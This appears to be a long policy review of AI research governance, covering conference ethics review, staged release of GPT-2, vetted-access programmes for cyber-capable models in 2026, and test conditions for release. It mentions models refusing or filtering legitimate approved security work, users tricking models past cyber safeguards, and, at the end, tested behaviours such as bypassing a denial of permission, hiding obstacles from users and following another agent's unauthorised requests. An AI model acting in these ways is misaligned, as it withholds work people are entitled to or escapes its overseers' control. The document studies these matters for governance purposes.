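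Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, though authors can also complete a checklist without much thought. The interviews can't show how common copied or machine-written sections are, because the sample was small and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part.

A compulsory ethics section gives reviewers only the authors' own account of the research. A reviewer quoted in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) doubted that anyone could tell from a paper whether the research had been ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up."

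Three of the four security conferences have research ethics committees, which question authors about flagged papers. The committees have no formal power to reject papers, but they advise the program chairs, who decide. Hantke and colleagues found wide support for keeping rejection as a last resort. Two interviewees dismissed the worry that rejected authors will publish elsewhere, arguing that a paper in a lesser venue has little impact. But a third had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

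### What authors change after a rejection

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to papers that receive an ethics flag. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, and the number per year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a publication database for later versions, read each likely match and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

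For each one, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted revisions to claims, limitations or the discussion of harm as changes to wording. Changes to procedures covered consent, release, access and oversight. Changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
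|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. In the other 76 (17%), they took steps such as removing identifying details, adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or changing how they released their data.

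To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. They do not report how often this happened, but authors have a clear incentive to drop concessions after a rejection, because the original reviewers have no further say over the paper and the reviewers at the next conference may never hear of the problem. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that the new reviewers would probably not raise it themselves.

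The team also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but kept the methods and results essentially unchanged, and likened peer review to a "coin flip". Another thought several criticisms were fair but that the central one was about presentation. That author's team cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, so authors may do a lot of work on a paper without accepting that its direction was wrong.

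The 83% figure probably makes authors look less responsive than they are. Nishi and colleagues followed up every flag, including any that were mistaken. At NeurIPS 2021, neither reviewer saw an issue in about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. If ICLR's flags are similar, many of the 217 unchanged papers had nothing to fix. A change of wording can also be the right response, since ethics reviewers often ask for one.

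The 17% figure may exaggerate the effect of flags. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. In six of the 25 histories, the team judged that the relevant practice existed before the flag.

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only ICLR, and three interviews can't represent researchers in general. They could not identify authors who had dropped a project because of a flag, which would be the largest change, so they may have underestimated the influence of ethics review. The 446 resubmissions are less than a quarter of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Because the study leaves out accepted papers, it can't show whether authors keep to conditions while a conference still has power over them.

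The main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and explain whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without passing the old reviews to the ordinary reviewers. This would stop authors from escaping a valid concern by changing venue. Mistaken flags would also carry over to the next conference, which is why the fresh assessment is essential. Conferences would struggle to detect authors who didn't disclose earlier flags where rejected submissions stay private.

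### Review before the money arrives

NAACL's program chairs concluded from their experience in 2021 that a conference is too late a stage for most ethics review. They also felt they lacked the expertise and time to judge questions such as data rights. They wanted to leave human-subjects questions to institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on human participants before it begins.

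Under United States rules, institutional review boards (IRBs) should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, and many decline to review AI projects that involve no human participants. Funders could review what IRBs do not, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' forms tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

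Stanford University set up a board to deal with these wider effects. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The board works with a university institute that funds AI research, and the institute does not release a grant until the review is complete. The process has five steps:

1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
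2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants don't see, and write comments, which they do.
4. The board clears the proposals that cause little concern and asks the other applicants to respond, more than once if necessary.
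5. The board makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

After early applicants named problems and then argued that they were unlikely, the board added a requirement to explain how the design would reduce risks.

The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It required responses to its comments from the applicants for all six large grants and for ten of the 35 smaller ones (29%), and three of those ten had to respond more than once. The board eventually supported every proposal, which could mean that the discussions fixed the problems or that the board was easy to satisfy. Its published cases offer some support for each reading.

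A team building AI tutors had to explain how it would avoid replacing teachers or neglecting pupils who were likely to drop out. It committed to two changes to the research, designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present and testing it with diverse groups of students. Another team wanted to detect stress in workers, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After meeting with one of the board's chairs, the team committed to explaining the privacy features of its design in every paper from the project. The board accepted this, although explaining those features won't stop an employer from building a version without them.

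Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the smaller grants, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. Among those who had been through at least one round of responses, four of six (67%) said so. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change, including one who was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell, and six reported no change, including one who had already collected the data the board was worried about.

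These results are not directly comparable with the 17% at ICLR, though they look better. Nishi and colleagues compared documents, whereas Bernstein and colleagues relied on researchers' accounts of their own work. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects answered the survey, and a few had applied to the programme partly because it included an ethics review. The study also did not measure what researchers would have done without the review. Still, it found that some had changed their plans while they had time to do so.

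The board has the most power over a project before the grant begins. It was not designed to formally require commitments from researchers, although some applicants volunteered them in their replies. The board planned to look at each project again through the project's annual report to the funder, but by then the researchers would already have received money.

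## Releasing a model in stages

A developer, like a funder, has the most influence before handing anything over, and staged release extends that period. The developer first releases a weaker version or offers more limited access, then gathers evidence on how people use it before deciding whether to release more.

A staged release needs a first version, a waiting period, a way of gathering evidence and a rule for deciding whether to continue. The first version has to be weak enough to release safely, but similar enough to the full model for its use to be informative. The wait has to be long enough for evidence to appear. Solaiman says that no standard length exists, and that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years. The rule is the easiest part to leave out, because Solaiman's definition covers any release spread over a period fixed in advance,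 even if the developer ignores the evidence and just follows the schedule.

### Larger models or wider access

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing four versions of the same design from smallest to largest because larger versions tended to write more coherent text. Staged release now more often means widening access to a single model. A developer might start with a few outside testers, open a hosted service to vetted customers (as some companies do in 2026), then open it to everyone, and perhaps publish the weights at the end, as Stability AI intended with Stable Diffusion.

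A developer that releases progressively larger models has to guess from each one how the next will behave. If it instead gives more and more people access to a single model, early users work with the same model that everyone may get later. The developer can also reverse a stage while it still hosts the model, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. But restricted access lets the developer choose who can study the model, whereas any researcher can study a small model that is public.

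### The four releases of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, often coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only the smallest version.

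OpenAI's announcement called the partial release an experiment and said the company would discuss the strategy publicly in six months, but it did not promise further stages. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, gives the full sequence. Sizes are in parameters.

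| Month in 2019 | Size of model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI was also thinking about later models. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who described the decision as partly symbolic. Staff expected rapid progress and wanted researchers to get used to cautious release before it became more important. They had also noticed that Google was working on similar models and wanted to frame the debate first.

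During the nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It looked for misuse by three groups: curious people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those sponsored by governments. Some people discussed misuse, probably because of the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that highly skilled groups are much harder to observe. The monitoring therefore gave OpenAI reasonable evidence about amateurs but very little about government-sponsored groups.

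### What the research partners found

OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to larger versions of the model:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe news stories that GPT-2 has written.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Oregon developed prompts that test for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a specialised subject.

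In the Cornell team's early tests, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible when a person had picked out the better samples, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In August OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. The team then tested text that nobody had selected by hand. By November the credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full one. The last increase in size had added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI cited this as a reason to release the full model.

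The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone outside the laboratory had tried it.

Detection was also a problem. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. In August OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and a 5% error rate is at least 50 times what that allows. OpenAI conceded that the detector was not good enough to use alone. Its November post gives no results from the Oregon or Texas groups.

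The partners were not fully independent. Under the standard agreement, they reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering findings.

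### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI published the largest version in November. Solaiman and colleagues cite the lack of evidence of serious misuse and the useful tools people had built with the smaller models, such as those for completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI also hoped the full model would help researchers working on detection. It acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give others a test case of a complete staged release. The senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

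Some of the evidence weighed against release. Extremists could adapt the model, and the detector fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had called for. OpenAI may have been right that these problems did not justify a longer delay, especially once others had published comparable models. But it had never specified what would justify one. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings might change its plan, but not how serious either would have to be. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the full model that autumn regardless of what its partners found.

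### Who else could build it

Withholding a model limits access to its abilities only until someone else releases an equivalent. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane describes what several groups did with similar models.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team didn't publish the largest version at first, but it released the training code and gave the weights to researchers who asked by email. The lead author checked applicants by searching for their names on the web. In September the team published the largest version too.

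In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of free computing power from Google. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain the risks but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, then told him that the model itself mattered less than the norm of caution it might help establish. Leahy kept his model private, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original.

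On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters. In tests of how well it predicted text, it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, mostly on versions they didn't need. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make the replica for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that gave users more control over the style of its text.

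All four groups had trained their models on Google's cloud hardware. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its chips, so its marketing helped shorten OpenAI's delay. OpenAI's own restrictions may also have shortened it, since the Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted from OpenAI.

These groups did little to coordinate their releases with OpenAI. The Grover team did not contact it before announcing their model, and Salesforce did not approach OpenAI's policy team. The Brown students asked some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and got no reply. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI could also learn little about how far most replications had got, because laboratories usually keep results private until publication.

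Several companies cooperated. The language model developers Hugging Face and AI21 Labs chose not to publish larger versions before OpenAI did. The chip maker NVIDIA published code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters but kept the weights. Shevlane argues that companies can hold back models more easily than universities because their managers can block a release and their public relations staff worry about the consequences. A university has little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

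### Precedent or publicity

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. He also found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook later withheld models, or parts of them, because of possible harm. Facebook kept back a poker program that could have helped people cheat online. These decisions suggest that companies were becoming more willing to withhold their work, but they don't show how much GPT-2 influenced that change. Shevlane could not interview the people who made the decisions, and he relied on a senior member of OpenAI for some of their motives.

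Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. One joked on Twitter that a slightly better score on a standard test had made the model dangerous, and others resented that journalists had tried it before scientists could. When the full model appeared, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) treated the warning as a running joke. Shevlane points out that this suspicion is hard to avoid, because a powerful new ability both earns its makers scientific credit and creates risk, so a warning about the risk sounds like a claim to the credit. OpenAI did want attention for its approach, but it could also have been sincerely concerned about misuse.

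Others thought the delay was pointless because anyone with enough computing power could rebuild the model. A professor at New York University told a reporter that one person could do it within a month or two. A close equivalent became public after about six months, though a well-funded group could have built one earlier in secret. The critics were right that OpenAI could not control the timing for long, but wrong to suggest the delay would achieve almost nothing.

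The episode is evidence that a laboratory can persuade some others to wait, but it is weaker evidence that waiting prevents harm. OpenAI found little sign of misuse while the smaller models were public, so the delay is not known to have stopped any attack.

### How much time a delay buys

The limits of a delay are easy to calculate. Suppose a developer announces a model and publishes it in full T months later, while other people take L months from the announcement to make an equivalent available. The ability stays scarce until whichever comes first:

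time bought = the smaller of T and L

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February and released the full model 8.7 months later, on 5 November. Brown students released a replica 6.2 months after the announcement. If that replica counts as equivalent, OpenAI delayed public access to the full model's abilities by about 6.2 months, and withholding the model for another two and a half months did not extend that delay.

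A similar delay would probably buy less today. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. Using the four-month figure for L gives:

| Case | Delay (T) | Lag (L) | Time bought |
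|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2019 | 8.7 months | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| The same delay in 2026 | 8.7 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| A short delay in 2026 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

In the second case, more than half of the delay would come after an equivalent model was already available. A developer that wanted such models to stay unavailable for nine months would have to persuade its competitors to wait as well.

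If only a few approved customers can use a model, even four months may overstate how long its abilities stay scarce. A competitor could offer the same abilities through a hosted service open to everyone before any open-weight model caught up.

### What the calculation leaves out

An average lag may not apply to the ability a developer is worried about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap for cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The same nine-month delay would then gain six or seven months instead of four. Lags also change over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks.

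These figures also describe closed models that open developers have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag from the earliest date on which a closed model reached an open model's score. By this method, GLM-5.2, an open model, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in June 2026. But the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, to GLM-5.2's 51, and nobody could yet know how long open developers would take to reach 60.

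The lag partly depends on what developers do. It grows if they agree to hold back for the same period, as Hugging Face and AI21 did for a while. It may shrink if restrictions lead frustrated researchers to build their own version, as happened with Grover. A developer planning a delay should therefore expect its own decision to affect L.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out how people use the delay. A short delay that produces a working defence is worth more than a long one that nobody uses. If websites need three months to install a defence, a two-month delay is too short, and months beyond the third may add little. People can also prepare without having the model. In May 2019 OpenAI published sample text from all four versions of GPT-2, so researchers could begin training detectors on the largest model's output six months before its release.

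### Making a stage more than a delay

A stage can inform the next decision only if the developer starts with a question that the evidence could answer. "Is the model safe?" is too broad. OpenAI more usefully asked how much more convincing the larger versions were, which its partners could measure. It should also have said how large an increase would be too much.

Releasing a model in stages also requires someone to study how people use it. OpenAI had staff and partners working on this, but the senior member told Shevlane that a colleague had warned him in April 2019 that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI had to search forums for hints because it didn't have the logs that a developer can check when it hosts its own model.

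Finally, before seeing the evidence, the developer should name a result that would stop the next stage. Otherwise it can explain away bad news, particularly if competitors are about to release something similar.

A staged release of a language agent can also gradually expand what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a laboratory hosts an agent that manages email. In the first stage, the agent can read messages and draft replies, but a person must approve each reply before it is sent. The laboratory appoints a reviewer from outside the project to check the logs for how often the agent tries to send something its user did not ask for. It promises to keep the approval step if such attempts occur more than once in 1,000 tasks.

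The stage also has to include enough tasks to answer the question. If the agent makes this mistake in one task out of 1,000 on average, and each task is independent, a trial of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of revealing no mistakes. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. The laboratory should set a minimum number of tasks for the stage as well as a date, because it would learn almost nothing from a month in which hardly anyone uses the agent.

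## Restricting who may use a model or agent

Many staged releases start with a small group of approved users, and some never expand beyond it. The developer has to decide whom to admit, what they may do, and how to remove anyone who breaks the rules.

### Levels of access

Solaiman places releases on a gradient with six levels. One of them, staged release, describes how access changes over time. The other five describe what outsiders can do at a given moment:

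| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer cut off a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher | There are no outside users |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| API | Send requests from their own software | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Get everything, including training data and code | BLOOM | No |

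A developer can restrict any of the three middle levels to approved applicants. A promise of "gated access" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether approved applicants will get an account or a file.

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a system without letting them freely copy or alter it. Solaiman considers an API (application programming interface) well suited to this because outsiders can do research on the model while the developer tracks their requests, but the developer also decides which experiments are possible.

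### How a gate works

A developer that restricts access to a model takes applications, checks who the applicants are and why they want access, has them accept terms, gives them access, monitors them and removes those who break the terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes each step in *Cyber Verification Program*. The programme relaxes the safeguards that normally block some security work.

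Applicants choose one of three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users, lets organisations simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

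Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. None of this shows what an applicant intends to do, so for the Red Team tier Anthropic asks for evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report, contract or client reference.

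This evidence is hard to fake, but an employee of a respectable firm can still misuse an account. The checks mainly ensure that Anthropic knows whom to hold responsible. Applicants also attest to their own security measures, such as background checks on staff, and Anthropic appears to rely on their word for some of these.

The terms prohibit using the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other purposes. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients, and can lose its access if it does so without that permission.

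Approved users never receive the model itself. An administrator turns on access for particular people, and if an organisation exceeds the user limit in either of the two higher tiers, it loses access through the API console until it is back within the limit. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak and has required individual users to log in with hardware security keys since September (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). This makes it harder to get around the restrictions by sharing or stealing a login, a method Solaiman describes.

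To monitor how its most restricted models are used, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though some customers are exempt. Security teams may dislike this because their requests can describe flaws they haven't yet fixed. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

### Why revocation needs hosting

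In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied, and sent the weights to those it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them without Meta's approval. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not delete the files from people's computers.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently passes a file on with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5% for 50 recipients and 63% for 1,000. The developer also loses control of whatever people make from the leaked file. Partnership on AI warns in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that a developer who has openly released weights effectively can't shut down the systems that others build with them.

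Access to a hosted model can end within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic thought the order was based on a misunderstanding about a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

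Whoever can revoke access to a model can also cut off users who have followed every rule. Revocation blocks only future requests, so a user who has already obtained a working attack from the model keeps it after the account closes.

### What to withhold from an agent

A team that builds an agent can publish some parts and withhold others, such as the scaffolding, prompts, tool connections or test tasks.

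ARC Evals (now METR), which tested models for dangerous abilities, faced this choice in 2023 when it published a report on how well language agents could act on their own. It had reason to worry about helping people build such agents, because the creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, had said he was inspired by a description of the group's tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 safety report. ARC Evals thought someone would probably have built a similar agent soon anyway, and noted that the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for such programs, had started independently before its work came out.

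*Managing risks of our own work* explains that ARC Evals withheld complete transcripts of its agents' runs and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. The group's best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall, but it was cautious because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. Safety researchers could ask for more material, and the group planned to share some with AI companies and policymakers. It might publish the rest once the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis justified it, but it did not specify a test or a date.

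The Auto-GPT episode is a reason for caution, but it also suggests that these redactions have limited value. Auto-GPT's author was inspired by a description of the group's tests, and the group could have prevented that only by not describing them at all. Removing transcripts and lessons about what works may still slow down someone who already has the idea and wants to build a better agent.

Each part of an agent raises a different problem:

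- **Scaffolding and prompts** are much easier to recreate than a model, because a skilled programmer can write new ones without a large computing budget. Withholding them saves little time unless they contain a trick that others would struggle to find.
- **Tool connections** are easy to replace. A team can publish an agent that works only with simulated tools, but users can connect real ones. The team can prevent this only by hosting the agent itself.
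- **Test tasks** become less useful once they are public, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI's new model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built an internal test from 20 newer flaws, as it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat a test that OpenAI keeps private.

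A university group may also have to follow the rules of the company whose model it uses. OpenAI forbids approved users of its biology model GPT-Rosalind to give outsiders access through an agent or service (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers send their own prompts to the models in its verification programme. A group under such terms could publish its scaffolding but couldn't offer the running agent to outside researchers, even if it had vetted them itself.

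### The vetted-access programmes of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model generally. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access for defensive work to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

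The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and points out that Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger. For instance, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers had fixed the flaw by the time of the announcement.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations for which a software breach would be catastrophic for others, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received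 access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that releasing such abilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), filters in Fable 5 redirected some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, and an Anthropic manager said they would also catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, so its acceptance of strong but imprecise filters may explain the apparent reversal.

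In October Anthropic opened the three-tier programme to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. Individuals could apply for some abilities that Anthropic had first reserved for chosen organisations. The price also fell, to $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among its early customers. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff. The application form, *Request access*, also called for a government ID check and a named person responsible for safety.

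In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. It has since split the programme into two tiers, Discovery for everyday work and Research for more advanced biology, each with its own safeguards. Approval for Discovery doesn't give access to Research, and only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model.

OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the policy that links test results to safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. They included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them. It said it would expand access once it was confident that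 the model had "the right calibration", but gave no threshold that an outsider could check.

OpenAI released the general version of GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to ordinary paying customers within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for finding and exploiting flaws, to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the higher of the programme's two tiers. It planned to include every approved Red customer over the following weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

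Approval can give applicants less than they expect. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, then the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2% for customers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and 1.5% for the public. Approval removed the filters around the model for Blue customers, but the model itself still refused almost all of these requests. Approval may have helped them more with routine defensive work, which the test did not cover.

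Restricting some functions to approved users also depends on the safeguards in the public version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters could use abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved customers. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way past the filters, and relies partly on monitoring to catch it. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may catch many of the remaining 8.5%, so the share of attacks that succeed may be lower.

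### Who gets left out

These restrictions let private companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had admitted about 200 by then, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. A large company with an existing contract and staff who know Anthropic has an advantage in getting access.

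Published criteria make personal connections matter less, but they can still favour established institutions. A skilled freelance tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, because it is closed to individuals. A new firm with no accreditation or public credit has to wait until its registration is a year old. OpenAI's separate GPT-Rosalind plan for academic laboratories covers only those at US universities, and laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI. The academic plan also excludes API access, so laboratories on it can use OpenAI's own tools but can't connect the model to their own agent.

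Restricting access also makes independent scrutiny harder. The organisations that know a restricted model best are often customers or partners who depend on its developer for access, and other researchers can't easily check the developer's claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, but International Business Times Australia noted that independent verification was limited.

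The companies can reply that they would have released nothing if they could not restrict access. That is plausible for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had no plans to offer to the public. Also, 200 organisations fixing widely used software can protect many people who never use the model. Access can also extend beyond the approved organisations, and *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into products for their own customers. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

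This is a good argument for restricting access, but a weaker one for letting the developer alone decide who gets it. A company could restrict dangerous functions and still publish its admission criteria, give reasons for refusals and reserve places for researchers with no commercial ties to it. The argument also weakens as competitors catch up. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a *TechCrunch* report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

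Refusal rates would help show whether a company screens applicants fairly, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not include them in their programme guides. Outsiders would also need the rates broken down by type of applicant and reason for refusal, because a company that rejects 30% of applicants might be turning away impostors or small firms with little documentation.

Vetting is harder for university groups because they seldom have staff to do it. Searching the web for an applicant's name, as Grover's lead author did, can confirm that the researcher exists, but not that the researcher sent the email. A small group could ask a named person at the applicant's institution to confirm the request, and offer accounts instead of files so that it can revoke access granted by mistake. If more people qualify than the group can supervise, drawing lots would at least avoid favouring people it already knows.

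## Testing as a condition of release

Someone has to decide that a model is safe enough for its users, whether the developer widens access in stages or admits only approved users. Developers usually base that decision on tests, and some promise in advance to release a model only if the results are acceptable. Such a promise means little unless the developer also specifies which results would prevent release.

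### What a test condition has to settle

A condition of the form "release only if the test shows X" can concern a capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries, or a behaviour, meaning what it does in practice. A model that can break into a server may never try to, and a less capable one may try often and fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists behaviours the company tests for, such as bypassing an explicit denial of permission, hiding an obstacle from the user, and carrying out another agent's unauthorised requests.

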